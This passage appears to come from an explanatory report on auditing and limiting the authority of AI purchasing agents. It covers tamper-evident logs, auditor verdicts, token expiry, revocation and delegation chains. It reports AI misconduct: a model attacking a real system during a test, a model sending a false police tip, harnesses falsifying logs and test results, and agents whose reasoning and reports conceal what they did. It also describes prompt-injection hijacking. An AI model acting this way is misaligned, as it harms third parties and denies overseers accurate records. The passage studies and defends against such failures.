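Most of these figures come from simulated work. The real test data were 38 actions by a coding agent, none of which involved an approval or delegation. Bindschaedler and colleagues also did not compare the blockchain with simpler alternatives. They say storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that an independent timestamping service may be cheaper for parties that have agreed in advance to trust it. A firm could easily make such an agreement with its regular furniture suppliers, while a blockchain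 makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers only once.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) designs the log to record whether each request was permitted. The firm signs a mandate stating what the agent may do, and a separate program intercepts every request the agent makes to other software. The program allows the request, refuses it or asks a person, without using a language model to decide. Each log entry contains the time, the request, the exact mandate, the decision, the result of every check, and the chain hash. For the chair order, the checks would show that the total was under $6,000, the seller was on the approved list, and the deadline had not passed.

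Adding this to the chair entry would let the firm see why the program allowed the order. Mandato also logs refusals. If the agent tried three times to buy from an unapproved seller, the firm would want to know even though no money had changed hands.

Mandato would regularly send a Merkle root to an outside timestamping service. In the EU, a timestamp from an officially qualified provider carries a legal presumption that the data has not changed, which could make the log more persuasive in court.

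Nobody has measured Mandato's overhead, because the system is still under construction. Racioppi aims to keep the added delay to at most 5% of a tool's median running time for 95% of the requests Mandato allows automatically. For a seller's ordering system that typically takes 400 milliseconds, the limit would be 20 milliseconds. The results for Agent Flight Recorder suggest that ordinary log entries would take up very little of that time.

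### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

The log of the chair order might include the office manager's name and the delivery recipient's phone number. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often require a company to erase their data. But if the company deletes the entry, the chain no longer verifies.

Designers avoid this conflict by keeping the personal details in separate encrypted storage and including only a hash of them in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that erases the stored details but keeps the entry's position, decision and hashes, and logs the erasure as a new entry. An auditor could still verify that the software allowed an order at 14:32 on Wednesday, but could no longer read who was due to receive it.

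The firm may have backups that are difficult to find and delete. It can instead destroy the key that decrypts the details, which makes every copy unreadable. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying an entry's key isn't enough, because the software calculates that key from a key for the whole batch. The firm must also destroy the batch key, after re-encrypting any other entries in the batch that it wants to keep. The software calculates the batch key from a master secret, so the firm could recreate the batch key unless it destroys that secret or generates its batch keys independently.

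In a dispute, the firm can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, and the auditor can confirm that those three match the published root without reading the rest. The other entries are no longer private if a court orders the firm to hand over the batch key.

Someone can also recover an erased phone number from the hash that remains by hashing every possible number until one matches. As with a registered spending limit, the software should attach a long random number before hashing. It should delete the random number along with the phone number.

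Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the firm's retention policy and whether the remaining information can still be linked to a person. For example, if the firm has only one office manager, an entry showing that "the office manager" approved an order still identifies someone. The firm should also store personal details separately from the price, quantity and seller, so that erasing a phone number doesn't destroy the evidence of what the agent bought.

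## What can an auditor conclude from the log?

An auditor can use hash chains and checkpoints to check whether anyone has changed a log's entries, but the firm usually wants to know something else, such as whether a person approved every order its agent placed. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim like that unless it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "our agent is safe" doesn't specify these things, so an auditor can't check it against any log.

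The method comes from professional assurance work, in which a practitioner asks before taking a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Suppose the firm claims that a person approved every chair order. An auditor could rewrite the claim like this:

| Element | Version that an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Policy | Purchasing policy, version 2: before the agent places an order, a signed-in employee must approve a grant that covers the goods, quantity, seller and total price |
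| Actions and period | Every chair order the agent placed from 30 November to 4 December 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the provider's software); grant log (the firm's authorisation server); order records (the sellers) |
| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

An authorisation server issues permissions, or grants, under OAuth. In this example the firm's IT team runs it, and the agent cannot write to its log.

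The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It doesn't cover desks or other weeks, and it lets one approval cover several orders. But because the firm commits to this version in advance, it cannot later choose whichever one its records support.

The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one order broke the policy.
- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every order, and every order met the policy.
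- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

An auditor can contradict a claim much more easily than support it, because a single order that conflicts with the claim is enough, even if half the other records are missing.

### Four chair orders

Zhao's hypothetical case is about emails, and the same reasoning applies to furniture orders. Suppose the sellers' records show four orders from the firm's account that week.

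| Order | Agent log | Grant log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 40 chairs, $5,900 | Names Monday's grant | Office manager approved 40 chairs for at most $6,000 from approved sellers | Met the policy |
| 2. 4 chairs, $700 | Shows a click on "Confirm" in the agent's chat window, but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Broke the policy |
| 3. 6 chairs, $900 | Names no grant | Missing for that afternoon | Undecidable |
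| 4. 2 chairs, $300 | No entry | No matching grant | Undecidable |

The second order contradicts the claim for the whole week if the grant log is complete, but a gap could hide a genuine approval. The auditor therefore cannot report the third order as a violation, but should report the missing afternoon separately as a record-keeping failure.

The fourth order has several possible explanations. The agent may have bought the chairs by a route that its software doesn't log, the software may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. If the seller also records which program placed each order, that record could settle the question.

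Even without the second order, the auditor could not tell whether the claim was true. If the auditor resolved the third and fourth orders, the agent might still have placed a fifth with a seller nobody had asked. The bank's records would eventually show the payment, but not while a 30-day invoice was unpaid. The firm could prevent unlogged orders by sending every order through a gateway, a program outside the agent's control that holds the only credentials for placing orders and keeps its own log.

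These examples illustrate the three conditions that Zhao sets for supporting a claim about an agent:

- Coverage: evidence from outside the agent's own log must rule out an unrecorded violation.
- Authorisation: the evidence must show that a person approved the details that matter, such as the seller and the price.
- Completeness: the auditor must test whether the log is complete separately from whether anyone has altered it.

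Auditors already apply versions of all three requirements to company accounts. The requirements are harder to meet with agents because the same software often takes the action, records it and records the approval.

### Why a click on "Confirm" is not a grant

The only evidence that the office manager clicked "Confirm" for the second order is an entry written by the agent's software, which is the system the auditor is checking. A fault in that software could create the same entry without a click.

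The entry also may not show what the manager agreed to. Suppose the chat window displayed four chairs for $500 and the agent then ordered four for $700. If the log recorded only "confirmed by office manager", an auditor could not tell from it whether the manager had approved $500 or $700.

With a grant, the manager signs in to the authorisation server and approves stated terms. The server records the approval and issues a token that the gateway can check before sending the order. A $700 order would fail this check if the grant were for $500. The IETF's AIMS draft makes the same distinction, stating that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

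Neither record shows what the manager understood. Someone who approves 50 requests a day may stop reading them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Zhao therefore suggests that a person approve a defined batch of actions through the authorisation server instead of confirming each one in the chat window. Monday's approval for 40 chairs works this way.

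### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

The proof compares two possible weeks. In the first, the agent places two orders with valid grants and logs both. In the second, it does the same but also places a third order without a grant and never logs it.

The agent's log is identical in both weeks, and so are its hashes, signatures and checkpoints, because they cover only the entries the software wrote. An auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict for both weeks. The only safe one is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the second week and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. An auditor who also has the seller's record of the third order can tell the two weeks apart.

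Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. Real software might do both. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Hearsay*, a study of the harness, which is the code that carries out a model's requests to other software and usually also writes the log. They gave aider, a harness for programming, a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced.

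The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, as expected, because the harness computed it over the false text.

Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file that changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions, which caught all 28. Anything only in the ledger was an omission from the log, and anything only in the log was an invention.

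That was the easiest test, because the researchers knew which records were false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before doing 84 new runs with a different company's model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records. The search for inventions raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent, a popular harness, had left out requests the model made. When the model sends several requests at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection.

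Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 logs, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

The ledger has to record more than the model's messages. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the ledger's copy of the conversation also showed a pass. The ledger's separate record of the test process revealed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed. A purchasing agent's provider could similarly change seller B's quote from $4,800 to $6,200 before the model read it. Every record of the model's conversation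 would then show $6,200, and only seller B's own record would show the real price.

All of these runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to purchasing. Whoever operates an outside ledger could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model company's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched. In commerce, sellers and banks already keep their own records, which could provide a similar check.

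### Three accurate records that do not connect

Independent records help only if an auditor can match them. Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A customer tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the customer disputes the charge.

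The retailer's record shows an order through the customer's account. The agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to that instruction. The customer may have given the agent access to the shop weeks earlier, and the resulting token still permits checkout. The retailer cannot see the instruction not to buy because it exists only in the provider's system.

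Under Zhao's rules, the claim that the customer authorised this purchase would be undecidable, because the records don't rule out that the charge belongs to a different task in which the customer did ask the agent to buy a shirt.

Luitel sets out five requirements for settling such disputes. For the chair order, they would work like this:

1. A signed record ties the office manager's account, the particular agent and Monday's task together.
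2. The task has its own limits, written so that other systems can enforce them. The manager sees and approves this version before the agent starts, and the provider keeps the original wording in case the translation is wrong.
3. The same task reference appears in the provider's, seller's and bank's records. It gives no permission by itself, and it contains no name or account number.
4. Someone checks the limits before each action. At checkout, the seller's system would validate the signed record and compare the order with it.
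5. Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

If the seller's system checked the order against all the firm's limits, the seller could learn the firm's $6,000 ceiling. The firm's gateway or bank could check the price instead and send the seller only a signed statement that the order passed.

The task reference also creates a privacy risk, because it lets companies link a customer's activity across their systems. Luitel would make each reference short-lived and visible only to the companies taking part in the task.

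US policy does not yet require such a connection. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies. A February 2026 draft paper from NIST, the US standards agency, proposes starting with agents that operate inside an organisation and addressing those from untrusted outside sources later.

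### Does the log explain why the agent acted?

Suppose the records all connect and show that the agent saw seller B's quote of $4,800, then paid seller A $5,900 for equally good chairs. The firm will want to know why. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can store this text, called a chain of thought.

Agent Flight Recorder leaves the agent's written reasoning out of the log, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The advice makes sense if the written reasoning reflects what influenced the decision, but the evidence for that is mixed.

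A common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint when its answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. An agent adding up delivery charges from six sellers may therefore leave a reliable record of the arithmetic. Choosing between two similar offers takes little working out, so an auditor can put less trust in the reasons the agent writes for that choice.

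The source of the influence matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 openly available models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a call to another program. For answers that followed the preference, the researchers checked how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to follow it.

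All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the clue came from another program, by 8 to 77 percentage points. There was a related gap in how often answers followed a clue without the model recording the decision. Asking models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed this second gap for seven models and widened it for four. A second AI model tried to detect the clues' influence from transcripts. When the clues came from other programs, it did not do measurably better when it saw the reasoning than when it saw only the answer.

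A purchasing agent learns nearly everything it knows about sellers from the output of other programs, such as product pages and quotes. If wording on seller A's page changed the agent's choice, its reasoning may well not mention it. However, Gema and colleagues tested opinions and advice, not purchases, and used another AI model to judge whether the reasoning recorded a decision.

Exact figures in this field also vary with how researchers extract a conclusion from free text. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured rate of mismatch between an agent's stated and actual decisions differed about tenfold depending on whether researchers used a crude text search or an explicit label for the decision.

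The report an agent writes after finishing leaves out most of what the agent did. Across 5,115 sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the agents' actions. A report has to be shorter than the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", which an auditor often cannot confirm directly from an action log.

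An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts behind it and checking whether the agent acts differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system during a cybersecurity exercise while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the system was real, the model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

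The firm could do the same with the chair order. If the agent wrote that it chose seller A for faster delivery, the auditor could replay the decision with equal delivery times. If the agent still chose seller A in most of 50 replays, delivery time was probably not the main reason. Replaying the decision requires a log of everything the agent read and a provider that keeps the old version of the model available.

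### The cost of reading

Even complete records are of little use until someone looks at them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted a message saying it might have seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description.

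Anthropic told Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days later, and described the case publicly in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the message. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. There was evidence of the message at both Anthropic and the website, but nobody had connected it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

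A log check might not have caught the false tip. The model's instructions banned several risky actions, including buying things, logging in to websites and making destructive submissions. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, which Bot Mutiny quotes. An auditor checking the log for logins and purchases would have found nothing wrong. Software cannot determine whether a false tip is "destructive" by comparing fields, because that requires judgement.

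This kind of judgement takes a lot of work when there are many records. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. SecurityWeek reports that this review missed a separate batch, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned that batch and found a fourth incident, from January.

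Anthropic's later two-stage sweep covered 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person would need roughly 4,000 working years to read them all. Automated filters reduce the work, but a filter that wrongly flagged only one transcript in a thousand would still leave about 481,000 for someone to read.

Chair orders are much easier to check, because software can answer most of the questions by comparing fields. A program could match the agent log, the grants and the sellers' orders every night and send the office manager only the mismatches. In the example above, it would pass the first order and flag the other three.

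## When should delegated authority end, and how is it withdrawn?

An audit finds a bad order after the agent has placed it. If the agent's authority has already ended, the seller or the bank can refuse the order instead. Authority can end in four ways, and whoever checks a request needs different information for each:

| Authority ends | In the chair order | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
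| At a set time | Friday at 17:00 | A clock |
| When the task is complete | A seller confirms 40 chairs | News of the confirmed order |
| When the budget is spent | Orders reach $6,000 | The running total for every copy of the agent |
| On revocation | The firm cancels on Wednesday | News of the cancellation |

Of the four endings, a seller's system can check only the set time by itself, using its clock. The other three depend on messages, which can arrive late or not at all. For example, the system cannot detect without a message that a rival has already sold the firm 40 chairs.

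### Who checks the time

A token usually includes its creation and expiry times. The issuer signs both along with the permissions, so the agent cannot change the expiry time without invalidating the signature. Expiry only works if the seller's system or the firm's gateway checks each order the agent sends, comparing the expiry time with its own clock and refusing the order if that time has passed.

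*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft extension to OAuth, recommends that no token last longer than 90 days and that tokens have much shorter lifetimes in practice. AP2 advises the shortest expiry that works. Because computers' clocks differ slightly, Niyikiza's draft also recommends accepting a token whose creation time is up to 30 seconds ahead of the checker's clock.

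Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) give an example in *AGENTCAP* of a payment permission that lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The payee's details must not come only from untrusted text, such as a web page the agent has read. They tested the system on two standard sets of tasks in which attackers plant text to hijack an agent. It reduced the attackers' success rate for both models tested, and to zero for GPT-5.4. The check on the payee probably helped more than the short time limit, because a hijacked agent can send a payment in well under 30 seconds.

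### Getting a revocation to every checker

A token contains its expiry time, but sellers have to be told separately if it is revoked. Suppose the firm cancels the purchase on Wednesday at 14:00 and tells its authorisation server. Seller A's system verifies tokens with the server's public key and never contacts the server, so it will find a valid signature and a Friday deadline, and accept the order. If the agent could order from any of ten sellers, all ten have to be notified. A legal right to revoke, such as the one in the AI AGENT Act, also depends on these notifications.

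One remedy is a status list, which the issuer publishes and sellers download at intervals. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft, combines status lists with tokens that a seller can verify offline. A seller that downloads the list every hour may still accept a cancelled token for up to an hour.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents stay fixed after the issuer creates it. They would keep each delegation as a live record, with expiry as one of its conditions, and check the record at every request. A cancellation would then take effect at the next request. But sellers cannot check the delegation while the record is unreachable. Bucci and Lu recommend refusing requests in that case, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on identity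 standards. An outage at 16:55 on Friday could therefore leave the firm without its chairs.

Even a live check leaves a small gap, because the firm may cancel just as the seller accepts the order. Bucci and Lu recommend deciding in advance whether such orders go ahead and how to record them.

Revocation can also be automatic. In the design by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8. Every refused request or suspicious outcome multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row take it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second and all its permissions after the third. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Automatic revocation would stop a hijacked agent much faster than a manager could. But a badly written policy that refused legitimate requests could also shut down an agent that was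 working properly.

### How much a shorter life saves

Suppose an attacker takes over an agent and spends $200 an hour until the agent's credential stops working. If the takeover is equally likely at any moment in the credential's life, half of that life remains on average. With a 24-hour credential and no revocation, the expected loss is $200 × 12 = $2,400.

Now suppose the firm notices and revokes the credential everywhere D hours after the takeover. If the takeover comes in the first T − D hours, the attacker has the full D hours to spend. If it comes in the last D hours, the credential expires first, and the attacker has D/2 hours on average. Weighting each case by its probability gives the expected time:

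D × (T − D)/T + (D/2) × D/T = D − D²/2T

With T = 24 and D = 3, this is 2.8125 hours, or a loss of $562.50. A one-hour credential has a lower expected loss, $100, even without revocation, because its average remaining life is half an hour.

The $100 figure holds only if the attacker cannot get another credential. A thief who has copied only the token loses access within the hour. But an attacker who controls the agent itself, for example through a prompt injection, can let it keep renewing its token every hour. If the issuer renews automatically all day, the expected loss returns to $2,400. Short token lifetimes therefore help against a hijacked agent only if the issuer rechecks the agent's authority at each renewal, including whether the firm has withdrawn it, whether the task is still open and how much of the budget is left.

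Rechecking also leaves the loss above $100, because the issuer first has to learn that something is wrong. If the firm takes three hours to notice and tell the issuer, the attacker has those three hours plus an average of half an hour until the current token expires, and the loss is $700. Revoking the token at every seller after three hours would limit the loss to $600. Hourly renewal therefore loses slightly more money, but it is much easier to arrange because the firm has to reach only one server.

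Assuming a steady $200 an hour also overstates the benefit of expiry. An attacker has no reason to spend slowly and can place a single $6,000 order in seconds. A one-hour token is barely safer than a 24-hour one against that kind of theft, so the firm needs a spending limit or a token that works only for a particular order.

### Passing authority to another agent

The chair agent may hand the payment to a second agent, which should receive no more authority than the chair agent has, and for no longer. Under OAuth, as Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, points out, only the authorisation server can narrow a token's permissions. An agent that wants to hand over a small job must contact the server or pass on its whole token. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the holder add restrictions without asking anyone, and Niyikiza proposes a way for OAuth tokens to do the same. The two agents' tokens might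 look like this:

| | Chair agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Place orders and pay | Pay |
| Amount | At most $6,000 | Exactly $5,900 |
| Seller | Any on the approved list | Seller A |
| Ends | Friday 17:00 | Wednesday 15:00 |
| Handovers so far | 0 of at most 1 | 1 of at most 1 |

The chair agent's software creates the second token, signs it with its own key and includes a hash of the first. Without contacting anyone, the bank can follow the signatures back to the firm's authorisation server and confirm that no limit became looser along the chain. The payment agent cannot delegate further because the chain has reached its maximum depth. Any agent in a chain can lower that maximum for the agents after it, but none can raise it.

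A low depth limit is not always safer. Niyikiza warns that an agent that cannot create a narrower token will be under pressure to share its broader one. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, makes the same argument against banning onward delegation altogether.

In an email reply to Niyikiza's proposal, Neil objected that creating a narrower token leaves the broader one valid. The payment agent might keep a copy of the chair agent's token and try to use it. The draft deals with the simplest version of this attack by requiring whoever presents a token to sign the request with the matching private key, which the payment agent doesn't have. But the chair agent still has its token and key, so an attacker who takes over that agent after the handover can use all $6,000 of its authority.

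Narrow tokens can also together authorize more than the original token, just as two copies of the chair agent could each spend $6,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes preventing this by requiring each agent to reserve part of the shared allowance before ordering. The system checks the allowance and makes the reservation in a single step, so two agents cannot both claim the last item. This requires a shared record, so a firm that wants a total limit across agents must give up some of the convenience of offline checks.

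### Revoking one link in a network

Suppose the chair agent and the firm's travel-booking agent both use the same price-search agent, which uses a currency-conversion agent. If the firm withdraws the chair agent's delegation to the search agent, a simple cascade would cut off the search agent and the currency-conversion agent, and travel bookings would stop too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose authority. Call the network of delegations G and the withdrawn link e. The agents to cut off are those that someone could trace back to the firm through G but can no longer trace back once e is gone:

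T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with an unbroken chain of delegations from the firm, and the backslash means "except for". The search agent still has a chain through the travel agent, so it keeps working. It should keep only the permissions the travel agent gave it, which means running the calculation separately for each permission.

A cascade can also cut off too few agents. If another company runs the currency agent, a revocation that covers only the firm's own systems will miss it, even when its only authority came through the withdrawn link. An agent can also be missed when the firm withdraws two links together, such as the chair agent's and the travel agent's. A system that checks each link separately will leave the search agent's authority in place, because the other link still appears to support it. The firm has to remove both links from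 the network before calculating which agents have lost authority.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The method preserved the agent's authority in all 320 cases where a simple cascade would have cut off an agent that still had a valid source.

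The method assumes that one surviving source is enough for the authority to continue. A firm that requires two managers to approve a purchase would need a different formula, because losing either approval should end the authority. Liu and colleagues also don't cover how everyone learns of a revocation. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes using existing mechanisms for real-time revocation that cascades through a chain of agents.

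### When the purpose has gone

A credential can be valid, narrow and unexpired after the reason for it has disappeared. The threat model by Bucci and colleagues sorts failures of delegated authority into five kinds. In the chair order, they might look like this:

- Authority not properly bounded: the token allows purchases of any goods, or has no end date.
- Authority not properly attested: no record connects the payment to the office manager's approval.
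- Authority not properly enforced: the seller checks the token when the agent logs in on Monday, but not when it orders on Thursday.
- Authority not properly authenticated: a thief has the agent's key, or the seller treats proof of who is ordering as proof that they may still order.
- Authority not properly interpreted: the agent buys 40 children's chairs, which satisfy every written limit.

Bucci and colleagues argue that all five get worse over time, because the firm's wishes and circumstances change after it gives approval. They call it "ghost execution" when an agent keeps acting with valid credentials after its purpose has ended. For example, the office manager might buy the chairs by phone on Tuesday and forget to tell the agent, which buys another 40 on Thursday. Renewing the token doesn't help, because a renewal in the middle of the night "does not re-authorize the mission".

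Bucci and colleagues would also have systems track whether the person behind an agent can still direct it, using five states from normal to permanently incapacitated. If the system classified someone as impaired, it would stop accepting new instructions from that person and allow only actions approved in advance. This could protect a person with dementia whose agent pays the bills, but it could also lock a healthy person out of their own account because they behaved unusually for a week. The proposal leaves open who would have the authority to decide that someone is impaired.

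Agents that run for months need a way to renew their authority without a person present. AgentBound, a design in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), splits that authority into two levels. The owner signs a standing delegation that sets the agent's identity, its widest permitted scope, its schedule and a final end date. The agent cannot use this delegation to buy anything. At the start of each cycle, the system uses it to create a short-lived credential for that cycle's task, tied to a hash of the owner's current policy.

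Suppose a growing firm's agent orders chairs on the first Monday of every month under a one-year standing delegation. If the office manager lowers the limit from $6,000 to $4,000 in June, the July credential will have the new limit, and nobody has to authorise the agent again. If the manager cancels the delegation instead, the agent won't receive a July credential.

This sensibly addresses the renewal problem in the exposure calculation, because each new credential depends on a fresh check. But the check only covers the firm's rules, and not whether the firm still needs the goods. A firm that closed an office in June and forgot about the agent would still receive chairs in July, unless its policy required checking how many it already had. Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported test results.

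### How the law ends an agent's authority

Agency law takes a change of purpose into account. Under the 2006 Restatement of US agency law, a human agent's authority ends when the agreed period runs out, when the principal revokes it or when the agent gives it up. It also ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. A human buyer who learned on Wednesday that the firm already had the chairs it needed would have no authority to buy 40 more on Thursday, even with a signed letter valid until Friday. The principal's death or loss of capacity generally ends the agent's authority too, once the agent has notice, although a durable power of attorney survives a loss of capacity.

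A seller may be able to hold a firm to an order that its buyer placed after losing the authority to buy. If the firm's conduct has led the seller to believe that the buyer may act for it, the buyer has what lawyers call apparent authority, which lasts until that belief is no longer reasonable. A furniture seller that has filled the same buyer's orders every month for a year can usually hold the firm to the next one if nobody has told it that the buyer has left. Firms therefore notify their regular suppliers when a purchasing manager leaves.

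Under the prevailing view, software is not a legal agent, so a court would have to apply these rules by analogy or look directly at what the firm led the seller to believe. Either way, an expiry time that the seller can read should help the firm, because a seller that accepts an order on Saturday with a token that expired on Friday can hardly say it had reason to trust the token. The firm's position is weaker if it revoked the token but the revocation never reached the seller, because the token still looked valid. Its position would be stronger if the seller had agreed to check a status list but didn't.

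### The cost of asking again

Legally required renewal caused problems in open banking, which lets customers connect budgeting apps and other outside services to their bank accounts. From September 2019, EU rules generally made customers log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected. A small firm with accounts at five banks would have had to do this about 20 times a year. Apps lost customers who never completed the renewal, and regulators relaxed the rule. In 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority decided to replace the repeated bank login with a simpler confirmation to the app provider every 90 days. The EU lengthened its interval to 180 days from July 2023.

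Some connections presumably lapsed because customers had stopped using the app, and expiry is partly meant to end access that people have forgotten about. An app that only reads balances can do less damage than an agent that spends money, so purchasing agents may justify more frequent checks. But the experience suggests that a firm will soon tire of an agent that needs a full approval every few days.

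People who do renew an agent's authority may not read what they are approving. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who face the same check for every action, however trivial, may grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. Frequent approval requests could therefore leave an agent with more power than a single request that the person considered carefully.

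Renewing an agent's token need not require a person to approve the task again. From Monday at 9:00 to Friday at 17:00 is 104 hours, so an agent with one-hour tokens needs 103 renewals. Software can handle these by checking the budget, the revocation list and the current policy. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing a person's approval while its conditions hold, and asking again only when the agent needs wider permission or the instruction is ambiguous. The agent would then contact the office manager if the best offer came to $6,200, but not each time its token expired.

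### Tasks that outlast their credentials

Agents can now do much longer tasks, for which a short expiry might seem impractical. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

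A time horizon cannot be compared directly with a credential's life. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and an agent may finish it much faster (Fithian 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 20 hours could mean anything from about 9 to 46. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a firm should expect tasks to get longer even though the current horizon is uncertain.

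How long a purchasing agent needs authority depends more on waiting than on the model's skill. The agent may need only minutes to compare offers but three days to receive them, and it doesn't need the power to pay while it waits. The firm could give it a token that lasts until Friday but only allows it to request quotes, which is the least dangerous permission, and issue a 30-second payment token once the agent has chosen a seller.

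### Half-finished purchases

Ending authority safely is harder in the middle of a transaction. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Suppose the agent sends the $5,900 order at 14:00 on Wednesday, the connection fails before the seller replies, and the firm revokes the agent's authority at 14:01. The revocation prevents a second attempt, but the firm still doesn't know whether the first one succeeded.

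Until the firm knows whether the order went through, it should treat the $5,900 as spent. If it released the money to another agent, it might buy 80 chairs. If it held the money forever and the order had failed, it could not make the intended purchase. Only the seller can confirm what happened. Some sellers' systems can report whether an order went through, some can cancel it, and some can recognise a repeated order number and ignore the duplicate.

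Order numbers work well for ordinary software because it repeats a failed request exactly. An AI agent may instead split the order into two lots of 20 or try another seller, and the new requests will not match the old number. The firm's gateway should therefore keep the reservation for the whole task, so that the agent cannot replace it.

A deadline can cause the same trouble without any fault or attack. If seller A accepts the order at 16:59 on Friday and requests payment at 17:01, a strict 17:00 expiry leaves the firm with a contract and an agent that cannot pay. To avoid this, the firm could end the agent's power to place orders at 17:00 but still let the gateway pay for, check or cancel orders that sellers had accepted by then.

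## How do shared standards let one firm's agent buy from another firm's system?

A buying firm can set limits and an expiry time on its agent's authority, but these protect the firm only if the seller's and the bank's systems can read them. Without a shared standard, every provider of purchasing agents would need a separate arrangement with every seller. For 20 providers and 5,000 sellers, that means 100,000 arrangements. With a shared standard, each of the 5,020 companies would implement it once.

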